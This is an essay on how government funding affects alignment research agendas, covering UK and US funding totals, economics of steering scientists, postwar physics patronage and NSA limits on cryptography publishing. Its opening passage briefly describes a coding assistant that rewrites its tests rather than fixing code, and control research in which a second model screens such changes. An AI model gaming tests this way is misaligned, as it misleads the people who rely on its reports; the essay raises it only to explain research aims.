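# What happens to alignment research agendas when governments become major funders

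## Who pays for alignment research now, and what does a government add?

Alignment research is work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what people intend. AI companies and a small number of philanthropists paid for most of it in its early years. Governments now fund it too. They give grants to universities and nonprofits and run institutes that test new models, and the US government has placed part of the research inside a national security programme. Governments have funded cryptography, climate modelling and the study of dangerous microbes for decades, with mixed results. How much of that experience applies to alignment research depends partly on how much of its funding comes from governments, which is harder to work out than the headlines suggest.

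Suppose a company trains a coding assistant by rewarding it whenever a program passes its tests. The assistant may learn to rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. Looking for a training method that doesn't teach this habit is an example of alignment research.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model and why it behaves as it does. A model consists of billions of numbers set by training rather than written by a programmer, so nobody can tell from the code why it did something. An interpretability researcher might record the assistant's internal activity while it rewrites the tests, look for a pattern that appears only then, and suppress that pattern to see whether the cheating stops.

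Control research is work on keeping an AI system's actions safe even if nobody can trust the system. Here the researcher assumes the assistant may cheat and might, for example, have a second model screen every change to the test files and hold any unusual ones for a person to review.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British science ministry, separates control from alignment in *Our priority research areas*. Control is the study of how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they may attempt them, and alignment is the study of how to design systems that do not attempt them. Interpretability research can serve either purpose. Funders often label all of this work "alignment", so their totals seldom show how much money goes to each.

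### What each payer spends

The AI companies probably spend the most, but their spending is the hardest to measure. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes heavy investment in the company's own alignment and safety research but gives no sum. For a sense of scale, Anthropic alone had operating expenses of more than $12 billion in 2025, according to *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (Collins, 2026). If, purely as an illustration, one per cent of that went on alignment, it would come to more than $120 million. Even the companies would find the true share hard to define, because work that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it easier to sell.

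In 2026 Coefficient Giving, the American philanthropic funder known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, granted $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit that works on alignment theory and experiments tied to it. Resolution describes $108 million of the grant as a base, which includes a small budget for regranting to others. The remaining $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. Resolution had initially set out to raise $100–150 million and planned to grow to 40–80 full-time staff in two years. If the early work succeeds, it plans to seek at least ten times as much money. Its founders also expect new philanthropic money from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's stock market listing.

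The British government is the most visible funder among governments. UK AISI says its funding is £66 million per financial year (about $88 million at the late October 2026 exchange rate). In October 2026 the Chancellor announced an additional £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), which would fund it for a little under two years at its stated rate.

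The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026), is far smaller. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A bill that a House committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew the right amount. In November, the Associated Press still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

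American money for university research comes through a separate programme, AI Forge, which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA, the defence department's agency for advanced research, run jointly in collaboration with CAISI. It covers interpretability, control and robustness against deliberate attack. Granted AI (2026) reported planned awards of $750,000 to $3 million for projects of up to a year. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the programme had 129 participating institutions and no active projects by late August.

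| Payer and recipient | Sum | In US dollars | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving to Resolution | $108m base, $52m conditional | $160m | Alignment research |
| Governments, companies and philanthropists to the Alignment Project | £27m | $36m | Grants to 60 outside projects |
| UK government to AISI, regular budget | £66m a year | $88m a year | Testing, in-house research, grants |
| UK government to AISI, October 2026 | £120m extra | $161m | Testing, research, technical standards |
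| US government to CAISI | up to $10m a year | $10m a year | Testing and standards |

### Whose money is in the Alignment Project?

The Alignment Project is the fund through which AISI pays outside researchers to work on alignment and control. A good part of its £27 million comes from companies, philanthropies and venture funders, though people often cite the whole sum as government money. The fund opened in July 2025 with a little over £15 million and gained another £12 million by February 2026. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the backers. Besides AISI, the public ones include the British research funders UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Australia's AI safety institute. Canada's AI safety institute joined at the launch, along with the research body CIFAR. The industry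 backers are OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic. The rest are philanthropic and venture funders: Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy.

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, or 21 per cent of the £27 million fund. AWS promised up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists these credits separately from the grants. If the £27 million includes them at their full value, the two companies supplied almost 40 per cent of it.

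OpenAI has its own alignment teams, but it said it gave money to a government fund because UK AISI already had reviewers, partners and a large pool of vetted proposals. The grant would pay for more of those proposals without changing how they were selected. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than one in thirteen. Some of the applications were surely for ideas that researchers already had, so the count is a loose measure of new interest. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep an AI system in check, and a Stanford group working on training methods whose results are easier to predict.

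### Testing money and computing credits

The £120 million for AISI and the $160 million for Resolution are almost equal at October's exchange rate, but Resolution can spend nearly all of its grant on alignment research. AISI's money also has to cover testing leading models before and after release, advising ministers and working on risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks.

Testing shows what an existing model does, such as whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to misuse it. Alignment researchers look for ways to build models that behave better, and they need good tests to know whether a new training method worked. But a government could double its testing budget without funding any new alignment research. Some of AISI's outside grants also go to other work. UK government material describes a separate £5 million Challenge Fund, with awards of up to £200,000, for questions such as how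 to prevent misuse and how to protect critical systems from failure.

The same caution applies to the rest of the October budget. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, counted more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. One item is a £40 million unit that will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. The unit's job is to handle incidents rather than to do control research, though its staff may well use the results of such research.

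Computing credits also need to be counted separately. A credit lets the recipient use a particular company's machines or models up to a stated value, but it can't be used to pay salaries. The stated value reflects the provider's prices, which may be well above what the computing costs the provider to supply. Including credits can greatly increase a funding total. The new British biosecurity laboratory, for example, gets £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Describing this as £300 million of funding would treat the credits as if they were cash.

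The kind of credit matters for alignment research, as well as the amount. Cloud credits let a researcher run an openly available model and study its internal activity. Credits for a company's model usually give access only to its outputs, which may be enough for an experiment in AI control but are of little use to someone who needs to record the model's internal activity. AISI's "priority access" to more than £1.5 billion of public computing puts the institute near the front of the queue for machines that other scientists also use, but AISI could not convert that access into grants.

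### Where the state already counts

Governments still provide only a small share of the money for alignment research in the strict sense. Coefficient Giving's single grant is more than four times the whole Alignment Project fund and sixteen times CAISI's yearly allocation, little of which would go to alignment research anyway. The unconditional part of the grant is itself three times the Alignment Project fund. Governments pay for almost none of the alignment research done inside the companies.

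A university researcher looking for a grant has more to gain from the Alignment Project than from Resolution. The Alignment Project funded 60 teams, with an average award of about £450,000, enough for a small team. Resolution's money goes mostly to one organisation, which plans to hire experienced people and doesn't plan to train beginners. OpenAI called the Alignment Project one of the largest dedicated efforts to fund independent alignment research so far, and 466 institutions submitted proposals that fitted its scope. A funder can shape a field with fairly little money if it gets hundreds of groups to think about its questions, and by that measure the British government is already a major funder. The American government could become one through AI Forge, which would need to make a dozen awards at the top of its funding range, or 48 at the bottom, to match the Alignment Project's total.

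In Britain, the government's role in alignment research could depend on how AISI spends the extra £120 million. If it put a quarter into outside alignment grants, the resulting £30 million would exceed what the Alignment Project has awarded. If it spent nearly all of the money on testing, the government's role would stay about the same.

Governments also contribute in ways that grant totals don't show. AISI gets access to leading models before release, which few university groups could negotiate. A government can also fund research that companies have little reason to pursue. NSF justifies AI Forge by saying that many problems important to national security lack an immediate commercial use. OpenAI similarly argues for theoretical and exploratory work outside the companies, so that someone is studying the approaches that would matter if today's methods stop working. Resolution's founders believe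 that safety research inside the companies "has collapsed into too few total bets".

If that is right, public money for theory fills a real gap, though a smaller one than in 2025, because philanthropists have started to fund this work. Resolution went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. The Alignment Project took nearly seven months from launch to its first awards, with expert reviewers and a moderation board assessing a very large number of applicants. Governments will rarely be faster than philanthropists, but the Alignment Project's process did spread the money over 60 projects in eight countries, while Coefficient Giving made one very large bet.

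Government and philanthropic funding also overlap. Geoffrey Irving was still AISI's chief scientist when he announced Resolution. He did so with two colleagues from AISI's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project, and four people from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies the mathematics of learning to alignment. The founders say the earlier collaboration between AISI and Timaeus was one of the main reasons they joined forces. The British state thus paid for some of the work that led to Resolution, which an American philanthropist is now funding. Resolution offers salaries well above those at universities and nonprofits, so public bodies may find it hard to keep such people.

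### How a state affects a field

A state has more ways to influence researchers than the size of its cheques:

- Grants let people work on questions that nobody else would pay for, and can also draw them away from questions they would otherwise have chosen.
- Programme calls go further, because officials name the problems first and researchers write proposals to fit, as with the 15 research challenges that AI Forge has set and means to revisit every six months.
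- Conditions on people decide who may take part at all, and AI Forge, for one, is recruiting from universities in the United States.
- Limits on publication range from a duty to show an agency a paper before it appears to an agency's silence about its own findings, such as CAISSI's recent halt to publishing its research.
- Secret research by the state's own staff can take talented people out of the open field and leave everyone else unaware of what they have found.
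- Withdrawal of money can strand the researchers who had planned around it: the British government promised a second Alignment Project round for the summer of 2026, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now tells applicants that a similar programme is unlikely this year, though the institute expects to run other academic grants.

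## How far does money change what scientists study, and when is that distortion?

When a sponsor offers money for work on a topic, researchers can try to win it by changing what they study (redirection) or by describing unchanged work in the sponsor's words (relabelling). Both produce proposals that appear to address the sponsor's topic, so they are hard to tell apart from outside. Economists have made some progress in measuring redirection, mostly in medicine, where a few large agencies keep good records of who applied for what.

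### The price of a new topic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research funder, runs two kinds of grant competition. In open competitions, scientists propose any project within the agency's broad mission. In a request for applications, NIH staff choose a topic and set money aside for it. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these requests to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to switch topics.

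The data cover about 140,000 scientists who might have applied and 20.2 million pairings of one scientist with one request, which implies roughly 140 requests. Scientists applied in about one pairing in 1,800. For every pairing, Myers needed to know how far the request lay from the scientist's earlier work, and he borrowed the method that the US National Library of Medicine uses to find related papers. It scores two documents, *a* and *b*, by the topics they share:

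Sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ (λ*ⱼₐ* × λ*ⱼᵦ*) / *fⱼ*

Here λ is roughly how heavily a document uses topic *j*, and *f* is how common that topic is across all documents. Rare topics therefore count for more. If two papers share a topic that appears in one document in 10,000, it adds 100 times as much to their score as an equally prominent topic that appears in one in 100.

Myers found that moving a scientist by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread in these scores) takes about four times the usual funding. That is a small move. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, a dengue vaccine trial in the same animals would be a close next project. Testing a DNA vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys, would be about one standard deviation further away. The 2018 draft put the price at an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract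 in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Together, these figures imply a starting grant of about $330,000 a year.

Applications followed the same pattern. In one version of the model, a request that was one standard deviation closer to a scientist's past work brought 17.5 more applications per 10,000 pairings, compared with an average of 5.5. One standard deviation more money brought 4.1 more. Because generous requests also attract rivals, Myers predicted how many rivals each scientist would expect and held that number constant when estimating the effect of money. Without this adjustment, the effect looked little more than half as large. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the closest one per cent of scientists to a request had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

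First-year awards under the NIH's requests were about 9 per cent larger than open awards in the same research area and year, or about 22 per cent larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist, which is far below four times the usual rate. Applicants also faced fewer rivals, but the money was far too little to get many scientists to switch to very different topics. The premium probably attracted mostly applications from scientists who already worked on similar topics.

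The published paper concludes that targeted grants may more than repay their extra cost because more productive scientists apply for them. The draft had found costs and benefits about equal. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019), a summary of the draft for the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, adds that many scientists returned to their earlier interests once the award ended. If so, a short programme has little lasting effect beyond the papers it funds.

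The fourfold figure has some weaknesses as a general price for switching topics. NIH staff told Myers that they use requests to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, and a gap may exist because scientists find the subject dull or unpromising. Part of the estimated price would then compensate scientists for taking on a bad topic, and only the rest would cover the trouble of switching. Requests are also often broader than the political demands behind them. After the 2016 Zika outbreak, Congress asked for research on the virus, but the NIH issued a request for countermeasures against a long list of pathogens, so many scientists could apply without changing their work much.

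Relabelling is a more serious problem for the estimate, since the method compares texts. An applicant who adds the request's vocabulary to a proposal will appear to have moved towards the request without changing any experiments. If many applicants did this, the NIH's money redirected research even less than estimated.

Alignment researchers can probably switch topics more easily than virologists. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas a researcher moving between interpretability questions can usually keep the same computers and much of the same code. But specialised knowledge takes time to acquire in either field. Alignment is also young, and Myers's method needs a record of past publications, so it can't show how funding affects a doctoral student's choice of first topic. A programme might barely change what established researchers study and still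 change the field within five years through the students it funds.

### Restricting the money instead

Governments also steer research by refusing to pay for parts of it. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on cell lines that already existed. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and a cell line is a stock of them that keeps dividing in the laboratory. Making a new line meant destroying an embryo. Scientists could still use private or state money for new lines.

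*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated how the policy affected American research. It counted, by country and year, the later papers that cited the field's founding papers from 1998 to 2000. For comparison, it did the same for the founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off, which was another exciting discovery of those years but one the policy did not affect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American citations to the RNA papers doubled from 100 to 200 while citations to the stem cell papers rose from 100 to 125. Had the stem cell citations kept pace, they would also have reached 200, so the shortfall is 37.5 per cent, even though the field grew. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. The real analysis also compared the United States with other countries and adjusted for the age of each paper.

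American stem cell research fell 35 to 40 per cent behind the expected level. Most of the shortfall came in 2001–2003, and output recovered between 2004 and 2007. Researchers at elite universities recovered almost completely, and output fell less for papers with foreign co-authors than for purely American ones. Furman and colleagues infer that well-connected scientists found other money or worked with partners in countries with looser rules. Harvard, for example, raised funds from private donors. Private funding seems to have roughly matched public funding in the years after the decision, though good figures are scarce. No state funded projects until New Jersey did in December 2005.

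The restriction thus changed who did the research for longer than it changed how much was done. Researchers outside the elite universities had fewer ways around it. Even those who found private money had to keep two physically separate laboratories if they used federal funds for approved lines and other funds for new ones.

Replacing federal money with private money might also make research less open. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin, who first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, used money from the biotechnology company Geron because federal support was legally doubtful. The university's research foundation patented the discovery. But American universities also patent federally funded work, so this case doesn't show whether Geron's money led to the patent.

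Citation counts miss scientists who left for an unrelated field and those who founded a new line of work that didn't draw on the early papers. They would also mislead if researchers stopped citing stem cell papers to avoid a funder's attention. But relabelling is less likely to distort them, because someone who describes old work in new words will usually keep citing the same literature.

The 2001 policy gave scientists less federal money than they had been led to expect, but more than they had been getting. Under President Clinton, the NIH had invited proposals in 2000 but made no grants. Bush's policy was the first under which federal money reached the field, including about $24 million in 2005. Furman and colleagues acknowledge that the policy can be read as either a restriction or an increase in funding.

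### The dispute over postwar physics

Historians of physics have argued over a similar ambiguity since the 1980s, about far larger sums. In 1987 the historian Paul Forman counted who paid for American physics after the Second World War. According to his figures, as reported in *Cold War Classroom*, an MIT lecture (Kaiser, 2020), the military supplied 96 per cent of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954. Both figures include the Atomic Energy Commission, a formally civilian agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The military share rose even though Congress had founded NSF, a civilian agency, in 1950. Total spending on basic physics had meanwhile grown 25-fold in about 15 years.

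Forman concluded that this money turned physics towards what its sponsors needed. In his account, physicists chose their own projects and felt free, but had only "the illusion of autonomy", a phrase quoted in Wang's *The politics of big science in the Cold War*. Daniel Kevles, another historian, read the same period differently. According to the abstract of his *Cold war and hot physics*, physics "flourished" under defence patronage, including particle physics as well as militarily useful branches such as microelectronics. Kevles saw the result as a more varied field, which most physicists welcomed. Long after the Cold War, an essay in Berfrois reported that historians were still arguing sharply over Forman's claim that military funding had "distorting" effects.

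Forman's percentages show who funded physics, not what physicists studied or how much total funding had grown. If physicists would have freely chosen only a fifth of the projects funded by the larger budget, that fifth would still have received five times the whole prewar budget. A field can therefore do far more work on its own questions than before, even if they take up a shrinking share of its effort.

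Forman argues convincingly that money grew faster than talent. Nobody can produce 25 times as many first-rate physicists in 15 years. If the best physicists work on a sponsor's problems, a larger budget for everyone else doesn't replace them.

Kevles's evidence that physicists were content is weaker than it looks. People who would have hated military patronage had reason to choose other careers, and those who trained under it had known nothing else. Many people did train under it. Kaiser shows that after the war the number of physics doctorates grew twice as fast as the number in all other fields combined. Demography can't explain the growth during the boom that followed the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957, because the share of Americans in their late twenties was falling. Kaiser points to deliberate policy and incentives. When the boom ended, physics contracted more sharply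 than any other field. Much of the money's effect on physics may therefore have come through the people who entered the field, which a survey of physicists' satisfaction would miss.

The two-mile particle accelerator at Stanford is a useful test of both views. Stanford's physicists proposed it to the Atomic Energy Commission, the Defense Department and NSF in April 1957, at an estimated $78 million to build and $14 million a year to run. Wang, working from archives, found that the proposal offered almost no justification beyond the machine's value to particle physics. The physicists would have preferred money from the Navy's research office, which gave universities more freedom. After Sputnik, President Eisenhower's science advisers backed the machine, partly for national prestige, and in 1959 Eisenhower announced that he would ask Congress for $100 million to build it.

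So the physicists chose the machine and the government paid for it, much as Kevles would expect. But the earlier history supports Forman's view. Stanford had already built four smaller accelerators of the same type, all with Navy money, and work done on one of them won a Nobel Prize in 1961. By 1957 a much bigger accelerator was the obvious next step for people who had spent years building them, so their free choice was partly a product of earlier funding.

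The government also chose between physicists' ideas. James Fisk, who reviewed the question for the President's advisers, preferred Stanford's design to a plan from a group of Midwestern universities that he considered more daring but less advanced. The Atomic Energy Commission demanded tight financial control as a condition of paying. Wolfgang Panofsky, one of the project's leaders, complained that officials were deciding things "without consulting the victims". He soon became a consultant to the President's advisers himself, which makes it hard to separate the sponsor's wishes from the physicists'.

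### Distortion compared with what?

Calling an effect a distortion means comparing it with a baseline, which is strictly what the field would have done without the government's money. Forman and Kevles could not observe this baseline, because there was no version of American physics without the Cold War for them to study. People who complain about distortion tend to use one of several substitutes, often without saying which.

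One standard for judging distortion is what researchers would have chosen given the same money without conditions. By this standard the stem cell policy was a clear distortion, since scientists generally thought new cell lines more promising than the approved ones, most of which were contaminated with mouse cells. Researchers often know better than officials which problems are ready to be solved, but their preferences also reflect fashion, the equipment they own and, as at Stanford, their most recent funder. A free choice by alignment researchers in 2026 would likewise reflect the interests of the AI companies and philanthropists who funded the field's early years.

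A second standard is what would have been most valuable to society, and by that standard redirection can be an improvement. Thomas Insel, then director of the National Institute of Mental Health, defended NIH requests as a way to fund risky research that ordinary peer review might reject and to open up neglected fields. But nobody can observe which research would have been most valuable, and every sponsor believes that its own priorities qualify. In the stem cell case, people disagreed about whether it was acceptable to destroy an embryo for a treatment, which counting papers could not settle.

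Government funding can also be compared with what the next likely funder would have paid for. For stem cells, the next likely funders were companies and private donors, followed some years later by state governments. For postwar particle physics, it was NSF, whose budget was far too small for a machine like Stanford's, so the military probably expanded the field a great deal, whatever its effect on the balance of topics. For alignment research, it is an AI company or a philanthropist. A government programme that draws researchers away from theory would look harmful if a philanthropist would otherwise have funded their theoretical work, but much less harmful if a company would otherwise have hired them to make its current product more reliable.

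This last baseline is the closest to the strict one and the best of the three for working out what a programme changed. It is still unreliable because other funders react. NSF, for example, may have stayed small partly because the military was already paying for physics. In cryptography, defence agencies also did secret research of their own, so outsiders cannot see all the work that belongs in the comparison. Judging whether the change was good then requires a view about what is valuable, and the argument is clearer when people state that view openly than when they imply it by using the word "distortion".

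### An invented example with 100 researchers

All the numbers here are invented. Imagine a field of 100 alignment researchers, ten of whom study how to detect sabotage in computer code written by AI systems. A government starts a programme for that topic. Two years later the field looks like this:

| Group | People | Work before | Work now | Topic named in proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already on the topic | 10 | Sabotage detection | Sabotage detection | Sabotage detection |
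| Newcomers | 20 | Outside the field | Sabotage detection | Sabotage detection |
| Redirected | 8 | Other alignment questions | Sabotage detection | Sabotage detection |
| Relabelled | 12 | Other alignment questions | Unchanged | Sabotage detection |
| Unaffected | 70 | Other alignment questions | Unchanged | Other alignment questions |

Sabotage detection has grown from 10 researchers to 38, 20 of whom came from outside the field. The other alignment questions have lost eight of their 90 researchers. Counting proposals exaggerates the shift, giving 50 researchers in sabotage detection, or 42 per cent of a field that now has 120 members, up from 10 per cent.

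Let a year of one person's work be worth *v* on sabotage detection and 1 on the other alignment questions. The programme adds 28 people to sabotage detection, worth 28*v*, and takes away eight person-years of other work. If the 12 relabellers each spend a tenth of their time on the sponsor's proposals and reports, the field loses another 1.2 person-years. The net gain is 28*v* − 9.2.

If nobody else would have funded anything, the programme does good as long as sabotage detection is worth more than a third as much as the field's usual work (*v* above about 0.33), because most of the people doing it are new to the field.

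Now suppose that, without the programme, an AI company would have hired all 20 newcomers and five of the eight redirected researchers for product work worth 0.5 a year each. That work would be worth 12.5, but it would displace five years of other alignment work, worth 5, leaving a net value of 7.5. The programme is worth more than this only if *v* is above about 0.6.

The programme has to do even better to beat grants without conditions. If such grants had drawn in the same 20 newcomers and spread them over the field's usual questions, they would have added 20, and *v* would have to exceed about 1.04. The same effects can therefore count as a clear success against one baseline and a slight failure against another.

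These calculations assume that researchers are interchangeable, and Forman's point about talent shows how much that assumption matters. If the eight who moved were exceptional at their old work, so that each year of it was worth 3, but only average at sabotage detection, the threshold in the first comparison would rise from 0.33 to 0.9. The calculations also assign no value to the newcomers' previous work, which is wrong if they came from, say, hospital software security.

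In a real field, the hardest step would be filling in the table. Proposals are the worst evidence for it because they are where researchers relabel their work. It is better to compare the experiments, data and cited literature in a researcher's papers before and after the award. Rejected applicants are also useful because those who had only borrowed the sponsor's words will probably drop them and carry on as before. The Alignment Project turned down most of its applicants, so its organisers already have a large group whose later papers they could compare with the winners'.

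## What happened when the NSA tried to control what cryptographers published?

A government can also change a field by limiting what researchers publish, even if it funds none of their work. From 1977, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, tried to do this in cryptography, the study of codes. It had few laws to rely on, and Congress had written most of them for other purposes.

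Governments had long done nearly all serious cryptography in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which each person has a public key that anyone can use to lock a message and a private key that unlocks it. Two strangers can therefore write to each other securely without first meeting to agree on a secret key.

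A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical version, known as RSA. It relied on computers being able to multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, while nobody knew a fast way to recover the primes from the product. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports that 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report after *Scientific American* described the system. According to an internal NSA history he quotes, the agency regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, meaning legally restricted to people with government clearance, although it accepted that the two men had never seen secret material.

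### The Meyer letter and the arms export rules

In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference on cryptography. Meyer warned that the institute and its authors might be breaking the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which require a State Department licence to export weapons. He gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own.

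Meyer's reading of the rules had some basis. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) explains that the list of weapons included cipher machines and that the licence requirement extended to unclassified "technical data" about them. Explaining such data to a foreigner at an American conference counted as an export. Information already published was exempt, but a footnote made anyone who wanted to publish technical data responsible for getting the government's approval, so publishing without it might have been a crime.

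Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which topics he should avoid, and its staff wouldn't tell him. Stanford's lawyer now thought Hellman could legally publish. If the government prosecuted, the university would defend him but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. The lawyer also advised against letting two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own work. In October the students stood on stage while Hellman gave their talks. Landau reports in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that Rivest stopped sending out copies of the RSA paper on the advice of MIT's lawyers, then started again. The government did not prosecute anyone.

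In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the President's science adviser that ITAR was unconstitutional where it imposed a prior restraint (a ban on speech before it happens) on private researchers' cryptographic ideas. They thought a narrower review requirement with proper safeguards might be lawful. This advice would have reassured many cryptographers, but the government kept it private until a House subcommittee released it in February 1980. That month the State Department announced that the footnote did not require anyone to submit papers for review and that ITAR did not cover basic theory. ITAR still covered algorithms with an "advanced cryptologic application", which left researchers like Rivest in some doubt.

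### Secrecy orders on two inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the NSA a stronger power over far fewer people. If a defence agency advises the Patent Office that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep it secret. An inventor who disobeys risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order in April 1978 for a cipher device. He had already described some of the work in a technical report that anyone could request and in a proposal to NSF. The order required him to name the people who had received the report, which would have involved his colleagues. After protests and wide press coverage, the Patent Office lifted the order in June. Carl Nicolai and his co-inventors received one at about the same time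 for a cheap device that scrambled telephone and radio conversations, and the office lifted it in October.

Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the Davida order a mistake by middle managers. He had approved the Nicolai order himself after his reviewers disagreed, because he believed the agency should err on the side of national security. He then required a board of senior staff to agree to any new order.

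Inman also pointed out that Davida could have avoided the order by publishing in a journal instead of applying for a patent. He was right about the law, so it was of little use against academics who only wanted to publish their results. In fiscal 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications and issued 243 secrecy orders, all but 43 of them on applications that already carried security markings. The law could be harsh on the inventors behind those 43 applications, since no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified.

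### Who would pay for Adleman's research?

A funder can restrict publication without a secrecy law by writing the restriction into a grant. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation (NSF) and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all cryptographic work. NSF's lawyers had already looked into a similar claim and found no law that supported it. NSF agreed to let the NSA comment on the technical merit of cryptography proposals, but refused to accept secret reviews that opposed a project without giving reasons.

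In August 1980 NSF told Adleman that it would not fund the cryptographic part of his latest proposal. The next day Inman phoned and offered to pay for it. Adleman did not want the NSA's money because he worried that the agency might try to classify his results and cut off his funding if he refused.

Accounts of the NSA's motive differ. Inman told *Science* that the agency was starting its own grants and that Adleman's project looked like a good one to begin with. NSF's director had suggested such a programme to him in 1978. But *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the NSA had judged that open publication of the probable results would seriously damage national security. Both accounts could be true, in which case the agency chose the project partly because it wanted some control over the results.

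In December, NSF itself funded the work, but under a new condition that Adleman report any results that might need classification and hold back publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to the same wording in a grant for Rivest, who got his money in September 1981 after the two sides negotiated new terms. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment, so it mainly objected to being required to share results.

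The obligation mattered legally because it meant the government might be able to stop a researcher who had signed the grant from publishing. A Justice Department witness told Congress that the government could sometimes stop a disclosure if the person had agreed to secrecy. Without such an agreement, a statute or an extraordinary danger, it "may have no remedy at all".

### Inman's case and the researchers' case

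Inman first wanted a law like the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, even if a private citizen thought of it. The NSA's internal history calls his bill "dead on arrival". Congress wanted fewer Pentagon limits on trade, and the Carter administration was sympathetic to academic freedom. Inman therefore tried to persuade researchers to accept limits on publication voluntarily.

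The NSA can read a foreign government's messages only while that government keeps using a cipher the agency can break. A published attack on a similar cipher may prompt that government to switch, and publication can't be undone. The same paper might also expose American codes, which take decades to replace. In 1982 the NSA was designing equipment to last until 2030, and some machines still in use dated from shortly after the Second World War. Inman could not give examples in public without revealing what his agency had broken, but he said the House intelligence committee had seen documented cases of publications causing such harm. He also worried about what bright academics might discover over the next ten years.

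He proposed substantial limits on any new power. It would cover only a small core of information, the government would have to justify each restriction and get a court's approval, and anyone who lost money would receive compensation. These terms were much fairer to researchers than those of the Invention Secrecy Act.

The researchers thought Inman was defending the wrong thing. Hellman argued that as businesses came to rely on computers, weak civilian encryption would itself threaten national security. According to Landau, the Soviet Union had already profited from unprotected American communications in 1972–73, when information from intercepted calls to and from the US Department of Agriculture helped it buy record amounts of grain.

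They also doubted that anyone could restrict dangerous applications without also restricting theory. Davida told Congress that microprocessors made it easy to turn a theoretical procedure into a working cipher machine. A fast way to factor large numbers would break RSA, so a restriction on code-breaking research might extend to factoring, one of the oldest problems in mathematics. Foreign mathematicians would continue their work as before.

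Outsiders could not check Inman's evidence, so his argument depended on their trust, and he misled them on one important matter. In 1979 he called it "totally false" that the NSA had weakened the Data Encryption Standard, the government's cipher for civilian use. Declassified documents show that the agency had pressed IBM, the cipher's designer, to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and that the agency and IBM settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes 1/256 of the work of trying every 64-bit key.

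### Voluntary review

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group did not seek security clearances, so it could not examine the agency's evidence. It agreed to assume for the sake of discussion that some papers could cause harm, and in May 1980 it voted 7–1 to consider restraints on publication.

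The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was needed and partly because it expected researchers to cooperate more willingly with a voluntary system. In January 1981 it approved a two-year trial of prepublication review, in which authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. If the NSA asked for changes, it would explain why as far as it could. An author who disagreed could turn to a committee with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or follow the advice.

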